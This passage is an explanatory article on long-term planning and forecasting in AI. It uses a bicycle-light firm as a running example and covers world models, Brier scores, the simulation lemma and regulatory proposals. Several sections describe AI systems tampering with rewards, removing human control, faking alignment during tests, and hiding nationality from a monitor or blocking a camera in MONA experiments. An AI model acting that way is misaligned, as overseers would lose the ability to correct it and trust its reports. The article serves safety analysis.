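# Long-term planning in AI systems and the role of forecasting skill

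## What are long-term planning and forecasting, and how does one depend on the other?

Planning means choosing actions now by comparing the outcomes they would probably lead to. Forecasting means assigning probabilities to future events. Planning depends on forecasting because a planner has to predict the outcomes of possible actions in order to compare them. Long-term planning requires predicting outcomes years ahead, which usually includes predicting how many other people and organisations will react. This matters for AI safety because a system that could plan over years might pursue goals that people oppose.

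Suppose a small firm makes bicycle lights and holds 4% of its market, and its owners ask an AI system to make the firm the market leader within ten years.

### Goals, plans and horizons

The system may not end up pursuing the goal its owners have stated. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), propose a test based on behaviour. A system has a goal if the simplest explanation of everything it did is that it was trying to reach that goal, subject to other constraints. It doesn't need to have feelings or desires. Suppose the system sells lights at a loss in year two, buys a battery supplier in year six and signs up the big bicycle makers in year eight. If the simplest explanation of all three moves is that it was trying to lead the market, then market leadership was its goal.

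Barak and Edelman call a goal long-term if pursuing it requires planning over a long period in a highly complex setting with many other agents. Maximising a company's market value over a decade qualifies, but winning a chess game, designing a bridge to a budget or picking shares for next week does not. Part of the difference is that engineers can test a bridge design before anyone builds it, whereas nobody can judge a ten-year strategy with confidence until the firm has carried it out. The distinction is not always clear. One reader commented on the essay that scientists, whom Barak and Edelman class as short-term workers, also pursue programmes that take decades to produce results.

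A plan is the set of actions meant to achieve the goal, and its horizon is how far ahead it extends, in time or in steps. The bicycle-light plan has a horizon of ten years, or forty steps if the system makes one big decision a quarter. Forecasts also have horizons, which can greatly affect the probability of an event. If the largest rival has a 10% chance of starting a price war in any given year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one price war in ten years is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues use the same formula for the risk of nuclear war in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, and note that people tend to underestimate how fast such risks add up.

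### The three parts of planning

Planning consists of proposing actions, predicting their results and choosing among them. Some AI agents carry out these steps explicitly. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) includes a prompt (written instructions for a language model) that gives the goal, the history so far and the current situation, followed by a numbered list of candidate actions, each with a forecast of what the agent would observe next. The model then picks the candidate that best advances the goal, or devises a new action if none is good enough. The prompt includes a warning that the forecasts are uncertain.

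The bicycle-light firm's options this quarter might be a 20% price cut, a cheaper second brand, or an exclusive deal with a bicycle maker. The system would predict how each would affect sales, cash and rivals, and then pick one.

Looking further ahead takes more computation. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of prediction in language-model agents, describes a trade-off between shallow search, which needs little computation but is short-sighted, and deep search, which has to explore exponentially more futures. With five options a quarter, the firm has 625 possible sequences of decisions over one year and roughly 9 × 10²⁷ over ten. No system will compare them all, so a long-range planner has to think in broad stages ("build the brand, then expand abroad") and ignore nearly every detailed path.

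### World models

The predictions come from a world model, which is whatever a system uses, explicit or learned, to predict what follows from a situation and an action. Researchers use the term loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds it applied to video generators, learned simulators and models that produce predictions and actions together. The core idea fits in one line of Zhu's notation, slightly simplified:

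s′ ~ p(· | s, a)

A world model gives probabilities for the next state s′, given the present state s and an action a. It can leave out most of reality. A spreadsheet that links the price of a light to monthly sales is a small world model, and so is the general knowledge of shops and customers that a language model learns from text.

An agent can sometimes act well without predicting anything, for example by following a rule such as "match every discount the rival offers." Computer scientists call this a policy, meaning a rule that chooses the agent's next action based on a goal and what the agent has seen so far. For decades, some of them hoped that policies alone would be enough for general intelligence.

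Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that under certain conditions they are not. They considered an agent that can pursue any goal made of up to n sub-goals in sequence, and whose chance of success is always at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable. By offering such an agent either-or goals and watching which alternative it goes for, an observer can work out the probabilities that govern its environment. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a given result, the observer's estimate is off by at most

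√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is 0.24 when the agent can handle 11 sub-goals and 0.07 when it can handle 101. The information must be in the agent's policy, since the observer has no other source. So an agent that succeeds at longer goals must have learned a more accurate model, whether or not anyone built one into it. Richens and colleagues also proved that agents that aim only at the immediate next step need no world model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the main result to agents that see only part of their environment and act partly at random.

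This is good evidence that planning and prediction go together, but it does not fully apply to the bicycle-light market. The proof by Richens and colleagues assumes that the probabilities never change and that the agent can get from any state to any other. Markets change, and a bankrupt firm may be unable to recover. Also, n is the number of sub-goals, not years. Most importantly, the agent only has to know the odds of each step, not what will happen, just as a gambler can know the exact odds of a die without knowing the next roll.

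### Fixed plans and replanning

A planner can use its world model once or many times. It can fix the whole sequence of actions at the start and never revise it, which engineers call "open loop", or it can replan, observing the result of each step and revising the rest of the plan, which they call "closed loop" or "feedback". Most research on AI agents assumes replanning. In the loop that Zhu describes, the agent acts, the world changes, and the agent adds its new observation to its history before acting again.

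A fixed plan for the bicycle-light firm might schedule a new factory for year six, whatever happens before then. A system that replans would decide in year six whether to build it, knowing how the first five years went. It would still have to forecast, because a factory takes years to pay for itself.

### Plain and conditional forecasts

Planners need conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if someone took a particular action. The question "Will the rival cut its prices next year?" calls for a plain forecast, while adding "if we cut ours" calls for a conditional one. As amanda@ought wrote in *Possible Worlds Series*, a set of questions from the research group Ought, "Every decision we make involves an implicit conditional forecast."

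Suppose a price cut would gain the bicycle-light firm 6 points of market share if the rival holds its prices, and lose it 1 point if the rival follows. The second brand would gain 2 points either way. A plain forecast might accurately put the chance that the rival cuts prices at 20%. The system would then calculate an expected gain of 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 1 = 4.6 points from the price cut, and would choose it. But the rival is far more likely to cut prices if the firm does so first. If the conditional forecast is 70%, the expected gain is only 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 1 = 1.1 points, so the second brand is the better choice even though the plain forecast was accurate.

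Forecasting websites use "conditional" in a looser sense, to mean how likely B is in worlds where A happens. That can differ a lot from how likely A would make B. The blogger dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, gives the example of bets on a company's share price if it fires its chief executive. The bets may make firing look harmful even when the executive is terrible, because companies tend to fire executives when business is already going badly. Similarly, the rival may have cut prices in nearly every quarter when the bicycle-light firm did, simply because both were passing on savings from cheaper batteries.

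AI forecasters run into this as well. In *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, the forecasting company FutureSearch describes asking the model Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause more than $1 billion in damage if the United States paused the training of advanced AI, and if it did not. The model answered about 62% with a pause and 8% without one. It reasoned that Congress would pass a pause so quickly only after some great shock, and that the shock, rather than the pause itself, would cause the damage. FutureSearch now tells its forecaster to imagine advising the person who decides, and to let everyone else react to the decision. The company judges that this works about as well as a very good human adviser, but it bases that on reading the system's reasoning and reports no test of whether the causal forecasts were right.

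Such a test is hard to run, which is the main reason forecasting tournaments mostly use plain questions. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) explains that when the forecasting site asks a pair of questions of the form "if A" and "if not A", it scores only the branch that comes true. If the bicycle-light firm cuts its prices, nobody learns what the rival would have done otherwise. Dynomight's remedy is to make some decisions at random, as in a medical trial, but few owners would set their prices that way. Plain questions avoid this problem if they are worded precisely. For example, Tetlock and colleagues asked whether countries would officially declare that they had nuclear weapons, backed by at least one verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 or 25 years. A good tournament record is therefore direct evidence of skill at plain forecasts, but only indirect evidence of the skill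 a planner needs.

### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over all questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.9 scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25.

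The Brier score rewards honesty. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 0.7 can expect to score 0.21, while one who exaggerates and says 1 can expect a worse 0.30. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced the score. Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau and wanted a score that forecasters could not game. The paper includes an example of ten rain forecasts that score 0.095 on the modern scale, which gives figures half as large as Brier's original. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecast of 0.3 every time would have scored 0.21. Forecasters show skill by beating a simple baseline like this one.

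The constant forecast of 0.3 is perfectly calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. But someone who says 0.3 every day gives wet and dry days the same probability. Good forecasting also requires distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

Suppose the bicycle-light firm bids for ten contracts and wins three. One forecaster gives every bid a 30% chance and scores 0.21. Another gives five bids a 60% chance and the other five 0%. All three wins come from the first five, so this forecaster scores 0.12. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps the firm decide where to spend its effort.

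### Planning ability, goals and the means to act

The ability to plan, a long-term goal and the means to act are separate things, though people discussing AI often conflate them. A system might write an excellent ten-year strategy for the bicycle-light firm because someone asked for one, without having any long-term goal of its own. Another system might steadily pursue market share for years and be bad at it. A payment program can move all of the firm's money without planning anything.

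An AI system's ability to act on a plan depends largely on what people allow it to do. Barak and Edelman contrast an AI adviser with an AI chief executive. The adviser simulates the effects of decisions and explains its suggestions in terms people can check, such as revenue or market share, and people decide. The chief executive picks a strategy that may have no short explanation and that works only if the firm keeps following it, so the owners have to trust the AI. The same model could fill either role. As an adviser it could only recommend a plan, but with access to the firm's bank account, suppliers and staff, it could carry the plan out.

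Forecasting skill most directly affects the ability to plan. Barak and Edelman doubt that AI systems will take control from people, partly because they expect greater intelligence to help less as the planning horizon grows and the world becomes harder to predict. Long-range plans against human interests may be less of a threat if AI systems forecast poorly, or if nobody can forecast the world years ahead.

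## Why might an AI that plans far ahead act against human interests?

Planning far ahead does not by itself make an AI system dangerous. The argument that long-range planners threaten people has four premises:

1. The system can plan over long horizons.
2. It has a goal that conflicts with what people want.
3. Gaining resources and avoiding correction would help it reach that goal.
4. People could not stop it.

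If all four are true of one system, it would probably try to take control from people and succeed. Barak and Edelman call this the "loss of control" scenario and distinguish it from harm that people might do with AI, such as building weapons or running a repressive state.

### Where the premises come from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, listed several "cognitive superpowers" that an AI system might develop. One is strategizing, the ability to plan for distant goals. Others include hacking, social manipulation and technology research. A system could have some of these abilities without the rest, and Barak and Edelman mainly dispute strategizing.

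Joe Carlsmith, also a philosopher, made the premise about planning more precise in the 2022 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* The argument concerns systems with both agentic planning and strategic awareness. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans based on a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that the model represents, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. If the bicycle-light system modeled only prices, suppliers and rivals, it could plan product launches for years without ever considering that its owners could replace it. If its model also included the owners, the contract and the off switch, it could make plans that deal with them.

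In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat intelligence as a combination of predicting and steering. Steering means finding actions that bring about a chosen result. The distinction helps explain why a capable system might have a goal that people dislike. Two excellent forecasters will tend to agree about next year's bicycle sales, because only one figure will turn out to be right, but being excellent at steering does not similarly lead two systems to choose the same goal.

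Resources and freedom from correction are instrumental goals, which are worth seeking because they help achieve many other goals. Bostrom is also the best-known source for this premise. Suppose the bicycle-light system's real goal were market share, the fewest customer complaints, or the longest-lasting battery. More money and access to suppliers' accounts would help with any of these, and being switched off would hinder all of them. Noticing this takes little forecasting skill.

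The premise that people could not stop the system depends on how much help they have. Barak and Edelman expect AI systems with short-term goals to help people a great deal.

### Why a reward maximiser would gain by removing human control

Reinforcement learning gives a system's behaviour a score, called the reward, and adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, argue that this training is particularly risky for systems that plan over long horizons far more effectively than people. If a system's objective is to maximise its reward, and people may at some point withhold it, the system has a strong incentive to remove their control over the reward. They extend the worry to all long-term planning agents, meaning algorithms designed to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a given goal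 best over a long time.

Michael Cohen, a computer scientist, explained the reasoning in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy. Suppose the bicycle-light system earns one point for every day on which a sales report shows growth. It learns about its task only through the points, and two explanations fit everything it has observed. Either growing sales bring points, or a report showing growth does. Both explanations make the same predictions while people guard the report. But a capable learner will consider both, and will try editing the report if doing so takes little effort. If the edit works, the system can earn the maximum every day, and only an interruption can make it lose points.

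From then on, its main incentive is to make interruption less likely. The probability of interruption never reaches zero, and spending more energy can always lower it. People threaten the system's reward because they might switch it off or want the same energy. Cohen thinks a system in this position would, if it could, take over human infrastructure and probably cause human extinction as a side effect.

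Suppose an AI system earns one point a day, and each day there is a 1% chance that its owners will stop the points for good. Over an unlimited future, its expected total is 99 points. Better work that earns 1.2 points a day would raise that total to about 119, while cutting the daily risk of interruption to 0.1% would raise it to 999. Over a single day, however, better work yields an expected 1.19 points and lower risk only 1.00. If both options take the same effort, the system earns more by improving its work when its horizon is shorter than about six weeks, and by protecting its reward when its horizon is longer.

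Cohen acknowledges that the argument depends on several assumptions. The system must form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and gather information whenever the expected benefit outweighs the downsides. It must lose little by trying to tamper, and a takeover must be possible. The most disputable assumption is that the system would not rule out in advance that tampering increases its reward. Rewards shape human learning too, yet many people would refuse to enter an "experience machine" that gave them any mental state they chose. Cohen grants that nobody understands the brain well enough to explain this. The reply is that reinforcement learning is meant to produce agents that maximise reward, and agents that consider different explanations of where reward comes from will do this better.

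That reply describes an ideal learner, and real training may produce something else. Cohen said in the same interview that the chatbots of 2024 were technically reinforcement learners, "just not very strong ones", because most of their ability came from imitating human text. Developers have relied more on reinforcement learning since then. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) describes a "massive shift" in how leading models were trained over the preceding year.

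### Testing and controls

Cohen and colleagues think that tests of whether a sufficiently capable agent would escape control would probably fail. Giving the system a real opportunity to escape is too dangerous, because it might take it. A fake opportunity works only if the system believes it is real. A system that recognises the test can work out that it will be deployed only if it passes, and behave well until it is deployed. Cohen expects fake tests to work for years on weaker systems and to fail on the first system that recognises them, so hundreds of papers reporting successful tests would provide little reassurance about more capable systems.

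Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. The proposal includes mandatory reporting and production controls. A system would count as dangerously capable if developers trained it with enough resources that it might have dangerous abilities, even if no one had observed them. In the interview, Cohen suggested that regulators list those abilities and estimate how much computation each requires. Cohen called such a threshold crude and accepted that it would block some harmless systems. Systems that only imitate people would be exempt, and governments could relax the rules once researchers knew how to build safe planners.

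The definition covers only algorithms designed to pursue long-term goals, but a system might acquire such a goal without anyone intending it. The exemption for imitators is also hard to apply to models trained first on human text and then with heavy reinforcement learning.

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) accepts much of this warning but objects to basing regulation on training computation. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Agents now get much of their planning ability from computation they do while working, which the threshold doesn't include. Regulators would struggle to count that computation, because agents can store results for later use, share them, or learn continually.

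Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take before a person has to step in. Developers would first exclude any action that is dangerous on its own. Agents could then act alone for up to T steps if there was good evidence that all sequences of T − 1 steps carry very low risk. If several agents work together, the limit would apply to the whole network of their actions. A developer would give the regulator a list of permitted actions, the proposed limit and the safety evidence for shorter sequences. The agent could count its own actions and shut down at the limit.

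At the bicycle-light firm, this rule might let the system make 50 price changes, orders and supplier contacts before a manager reviewed them. This helps regulators, who can count actions without knowing the state of the whole world or what the system is trying to do. But the rule limits unsupervised action, not planning, so a system that kept notes could pursue a ten-year goal across hundreds of approved stretches, each of which looked reasonable to the manager. Osogami's safety evidence also has a gap. The paper itself warns of agents that behave harmlessly until a set date, and a good record over 49 steps would reveal little about such an agent. Osogami presents the limit as a baseline for further work and has no solution for agents that end up cooperating by chance.

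### Would training produce a long-term goal?

All these proposals assume that an AI system could develop a long-term goal that people oppose. Barak and Edelman question this assumption with three claims about how developers train AI.

Learning from distant rewards is difficult. If a system gets a reward only after a series of decisions, and each decision has some chance of leading to a dead end, the share of attempts that earn any reward shrinks exponentially with the number of decisions. For example, if a bicycle-light firm makes one decision a quarter for ten years, and each has a 10% chance of ruining the plan, only 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, of attempts succeed. AlphaZero, the game-playing system, could cope with this because it could return to any board position and try another move, but a firm can't reset the market to try a different decision.

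Recent work confirms that long tasks are hard to learn when the only reward comes at the end, and also shows ways around the problem. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) analyses tasks made of n sub-problems, each of which the model solves with probability p once it has solved those it depends on. With only a final reward, the signal-to-noise ratio in training is proportional to p^(n/2). For p = 0.9, that factor falls from 0.59 with 10 sub-problems to 0.005 with 100. In one simulated task, the system needed more than 12 million attempts to succeed once.

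To address this, Fu and colleagues give the model partial credit. They break a known solution into intermediate results and reward the model for each one it reaches. A model that reaches the answer by another route gets full credit, so it has no reason to copy the known solution. With these rewards, the ratio shrinks no faster than 1/log n under their conditions, and it can even improve as tasks get longer. On extremely hard mathematics problems, the model made progress with partial credit but none when rewarded only at the end. The best strategy under both schemes is to reach the final answer, so partial credit makes a distant objective easier to learn without replacing it.

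Gradually lengthening the tasks also helps. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) joined simple school mathematics problems into chains in which each answer feeds into the next question. They trained a small language model to solve chains of up to five problems and rewarded only the final answer. Training only on single problems, or on five-problem chains from the start, did not improve accuracy on long chains. Starting with single problems and adding one at a time raised accuracy on five-problem chains from 3.57% to 9.82%. In a simplified mathematical model, this method needs exponentially fewer attempts than training on long chains from the start.

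Other researchers have applied similar ideas to agents. *KLong* (2026) trains an agent on very long tasks, some built from research papers, and extends the time limit in stages. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) starts the agent near the end of a successful attempt and then moves the starting point earlier. Working out which of many decisions deserves credit for the outcome remains difficult. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, adds that noise in training depends on several things besides the length of the task, so no single exponential law covers every case.

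Better training can therefore reduce the exponential obstacle, at least where a computer can restart the task and check the result. By contrast, a decade in a real market would supply only forty grades even with partial credit every quarter, and the developer would wait ten years for the last. Fu and colleagues and Motwani and colleagues measured how often models succeeded, but did not look for long-term goals. A model that solves longer problems need not have any aim beyond the current problem.

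Barak and Edelman next claim that there will be powerful AI systems whose training rewards only short spans of output. The standard example is learning to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). They estimate that a worker takes in about 2 million tokens a year, so a model trained on a trillion tokens gets the equivalent of 500,000 years of reading. (The essay gives 5 million years, apparently a slip.) They argue that a system with that much training will get its basic abilities mainly from that training rather than from experience on the job.

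This was a good description of the leading models of 2022. Next-token prediction still provides far more information per hour of training than reinforcement learning, by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000 according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Developers now use reinforcement learning for part of the training anyway, because it improves reasoning and the ability to act. So powerful systems trained on short objectives exist, as Barak and Edelman predicted, but most of the best ones also get rewards that depend on long sequences of steps.

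### The "blah" example and the replies to it

Barak and Edelman also claim that training on a short-term objective will reliably produce a long-term goal only if the two are causally related or at least correlated. Their example is a language model that could make its own future predictions easy by writing "blah" over and over. The first few would score badly because they are unexpected, but after about ten, each further "blah" would be almost certain and score nearly perfectly.

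Suppose a language model receives 3 penalty points for each ordinary token, 10 for each of the first ten "blahs", and almost none for later ones. A model that minimised its total penalty would repeat "blah" instead of writing ordinary text whenever the text was longer than about 34 tokens. GPT-3, which Barak and Edelman discuss, did not do this because its training rewarded each prediction separately, on text that people had written. It therefore gained nothing by making later text easier to predict.

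Barak and Edelman give the example of an AI programmer that writes the tests for its own future code. It could write a faulty test, accept a low reward once, and then collect easy rewards on later tasks. They consider this worry unfounded if training maximises the reward for each task separately. But if training adds up rewards across steps, accepting the low reward once can increase the total.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, replied that selection for short-term success can still produce an agent with long-term goals by accident. Evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced people, who want many things unrelated to fitness. Similarly, training might produce a system that does well on each short task because this serves some other goal of its own. Barak asked how the system would have acquired that goal, but agreed that the possibility was an interesting technical question.

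One reply, known as deceptive alignment, is that such a goal could survive training once it exists. Imagine that the bicycle-light system has somehow acquired a lasting goal of controlling battery supplies, and understands that training will change it if it performs badly. It then has a reason to perform well on every task until training ends. Almost any long-term goal would give it the same reason, whereas few short-term goals would lead to equally good performance. Testing its behaviour during training would not reveal the deception, because an honest system would act the same way.

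A long-term goal could also arise from developers' attempts to correct bad behaviour. Suppose the system sometimes deletes customer complaints to improve its monthly score, and the firm discovers this a year later and retrains it using those cases as examples of what to avoid. Retraining might teach the system to leave complaints alone, or it might favour a system that deletes them more carefully and hides the deletions for longer. If the firm repeats this process, it may select for increasingly long horizons, even though it only wanted good work each month.

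Barak and Edelman conceded in a footnote that training on short tasks might accidentally produce long-term goals "for subtle reasons", but they expected preventing this to be easier than aligning a system built to care about the long term. Their claim is stronger against the idea that long-term goals are inevitable than against the possibility that some systems will acquire them. The comparison with evolution shows that selection can produce goals that differ from what it selects for, but it can't be used to estimate how often AI training would do the same, because evolution had millions of generations and no designers. Deceptive alignment likewise explains why a hidden goal would last, but not how likely one is to appear.

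### Training that rewards only the next step

If long-term rewards encourage long-term scheming, developers could try withholding them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed a method for this, which they call "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It appears in Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a system to choose the action with the highest sum of

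immediate reward + expected future rewards.

MONA replaces the future rewards with a judgement from an overseer:

immediate reward + overseer's approval.

The overseer, a person or another model, estimates how much the action will help later. The system's reward depends on that estimate, never on what happens afterwards. If the bicycle-light system proposed selling at a loss to gain market share, the owners would score the idea when they heard it, and sales five years later would not change the score. The system can still learn a long plan, but only one whose steps look good to the overseer in advance.

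The first experiment closely matches Barak and Edelman's AI programmer. A language model wrote tests for a programming task, then wrote code and was rewarded when the code passed those tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the code was better. This supports Barak and Edelman's view that separate rewards remove the incentive to sacrifice now for easy gains later. It also confirms that the incentive exists when training adds rewards together, even across only two steps.

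In the second experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on each loan from its summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its performance collapsed, while the MONA model's performance stayed at about the best level possible without knowing nationality.

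A third experiment used longer sequences in a simple grid world. An agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it saw the box go in. An agent with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box so that it could push in both and collect two rewards, while an agent that optimised only its next step did not. When the researchers added errors to the overseer's approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the job well, but it could still do so without cheating over a range of horizons. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) studies learned approval in the same grid world.

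These tests are small, two of them with only two steps, and Farquhar and colleagues list several limits. An agent can still cheat within a single step, for example by writing code that recognises the expected tests and prints their answers. It also has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the action it is proposing. The approval must not depend on real outcomes. When the researchers based it on what a second, fixed model did with the loan summary, the hidden nationality signals came back. MONA also does not guarantee that a system has no long-term goal. It removes one reason training might create such a goal, but a goal acquired elsewhere could remain.

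Cohen has proposed a stricter version, "boxed myopic" AI, which also limits what the system can affect while its rewards still count. The system would work with one person in a sealed room and get rewards only until that person pressed the button to open the door. It might fully understand how its advice could change the world outside, but those changes would come too late to affect its reward. Cohen thinks people could build such a system, though it would be somewhat inconvenient because it could not deal quickly and directly with the wider economy.

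MONA also limits what a system can learn. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which AlphaGo played in a 2016 match and which baffled top Go players but later turned out to be brilliant. A system trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. They prefer better monitoring to MONA for current systems, and suggest MONA for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate. A bicycle-light system trained with MONA could plan ten years ahead only as well as its overseers could judge a ten-year plan, so the firm would lose most where an AI system could foresee much more than the overseers could.

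## How do errors in prediction limit the length of a plan?

Small errors in prediction add up over a long plan. If a plan has 100 steps that must all go as predicted, and each does so with probability 0.99, the whole plan succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 0.999 per step the chance rises to 90%, and at 0.95 it falls below 1%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps a planner can take with the same chance of success.

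Researchers call this compounding error. The calculation assumes that the plan is fixed, that the first surprise ruins it completely, and that surprises are independent. Most plans can still partly or fully succeed after a surprise, and a system can correct its course by replanning. Reinforcement learning theorists therefore use a more flexible measure, the amount of reward a planner could lose because its world model is wrong.

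### The discount factor and the effective horizon

Planners in reinforcement learning often have no fixed end date. They use a discount factor, γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now. With γ = 0.9, a reward 10 steps away counts for 35% of its value, and a reward 100 steps away counts for almost nothing. With γ = 0.99, the figures are 90% and 37%.

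A planner that earned one point at every step forever would have a discounted total of 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). This number is the effective horizon. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. The bicycle-light plan has 40 quarterly steps, so its γ would be 0.975.

### The simulation lemma

A result from 2002 called the simulation lemma connects the accuracy of a model to the accuracy of the plans it evaluates. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give it in this form, for rewards between 0 and 1 at each step:

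|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

V is the total discounted reward that a policy would earn on average, and V̂ is the total that the model predicts. ε_R is the model's largest error in predicting the reward for a single step. ε_T is its largest error in predicting the next state, measured by adding up the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities of every possible next state. If the rival follows a price cut 70% of the time and the model predicts 69%, the model is 0.01 too low on "follows" and 0.01 too high on "holds", so ε_T = 0.02.

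The table shows the effect of an error of that size at every step, assuming the model predicts rewards perfectly. The last row uses a newer bound that Lobel and Parr proved.

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon | 10 steps | 100 steps |
| Largest possible total reward | 10 | 100 |
| Largest error under the simulation lemma | 0.9 | 99 |
| Largest error under the 2024 bound | 0.83 | 49.7 |

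If the model misplaces one percentage point of probability at each step, its estimate of a policy's value can be off by at most 9% of the largest possible total with the shorter horizon. With the longer horizon, the lemma's limit on the error rises to 99%, which is almost no guarantee.

Errors in predicting rewards do much less damage than errors in predicting the next state. An ε_R of 0.01 adds 0.1 to the limit for γ = 0.9 and 1 for γ = 0.99, which is 1% of the largest possible total in both cases. A wrong reward affects only its own step, whereas a wrong next state means every later prediction starts from the wrong state.

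Textbooks and papers describe the same formula for this error differently, some as linear in the horizon and others as quadratic. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the growth quadratic because the formula multiplies ε_T by the square of the effective horizon. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, calls it linear because one of those two horizon factors is included in the largest possible total reward, which itself grows with the horizon. In the table, a horizon ten times as long makes the error about 100 times as large in points, but only about ten times as large as a share of the largest possible total reward.

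### What the 2024 bound adds

The usual proof of the simulation lemma overstates how errors build up. It adds ε_T of misplaced probability at every step, even if some of that probability was already counted as misplaced, so over a long horizon the total can exceed 100%. For γ = 0.999 and the same one-percentage-point error, the lemma's bound on the error in total reward is 9,990, although the largest possible total reward is 1,000.

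Lobel and Parr instead track how much the true and predicted probabilities still overlap. Each step preserves at least a share 1 − ε_T/2 of the overlap, so after t steps at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ remains. For the one-point error, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, after 100 steps, the same figure as in the simple calculation for a plan with no room for surprises. Adding up over all steps gives

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

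The bound cannot be tightened, because Lobel and Parr constructed a case that reaches it exactly. Suppose a bicycle-light firm earns one point every quarter and can never go bankrupt, but a model gives it a 1% chance of bankruptcy each quarter. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the firm is worth 100 points, but the model values it at about 50. The error has the same effect as lowering γ to 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, which roughly halves the effective horizon.

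Lobel and Parr also give a version for a fixed number of steps without discounting. With the same one-point error, the predicted value of a one-year plan for the firm (4 steps) is wrong by at most 1.5% of the maximum, and that of a ten-year plan (40 steps) by at most 17%. When the model is used to choose between plans, the chosen plan can fall short of the best one by up to twice as much, because the model may undervalue the best plan and overvalue the chosen one.

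These figures are worst cases because they assume that the errors always push in the same harmful direction and that the difference between good and bad states is as large as possible. In a real model, many errors would partly cancel out or hardly affect the reward.

Even so, practitioners often report that compounding is worse than the theory suggests. Jiang attributes this to single-step errors that are larger than they look. Many learned models predict a single next state, such as an image, and developers train them to match the real one as closely as possible. A predicted image can be wrong by only a few pixels and still show something impossible. By the lemma's measure, this is the largest possible error, because the model has put all its probability on the wrong state.

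Small prediction errors do little harm when similar states have similar values and stay similar. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) includes a bound for environments without randomness that depends on L, the largest factor by which one step can multiply a small difference between two states. If the planner's actions do not depend on the state, part of the bound is proportional to 1/(1 − γL). For γ = 0.9, this term is about 1.8 when L = 0.5, 10 when L = 1 and 100 when L = 1.1. The bound no longer applies when L exceeds about 1.11, which is a problem for chaotic systems such as the weather. The harm from a model's errors therefore depends both on their size and on whether they fade or grow in that environment.

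### Why planning less far ahead can give better results

A planner with an inaccurate model can do better by looking less far ahead, even if people will judge it on long-term results. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) explains why. It distinguishes the evaluation horizon, which determines how much later results count when people judge the planner, from the planning horizon, which the planner uses to choose its actions. The bicycle-light firm's owners might care about the next ten years, while the system compares its options only by their effects over the next two.

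Jiang and colleagues considered a planner that estimates its model by trying every action in every state n times. They proved a limit on how much reward it loses compared with the best possible policy. Write H_eval for the evaluation horizon and H for the planning horizon, both as effective horizons, and let the largest reward per step be 1. The limit is then

loss ≤ (H_eval − H) + 2H²e

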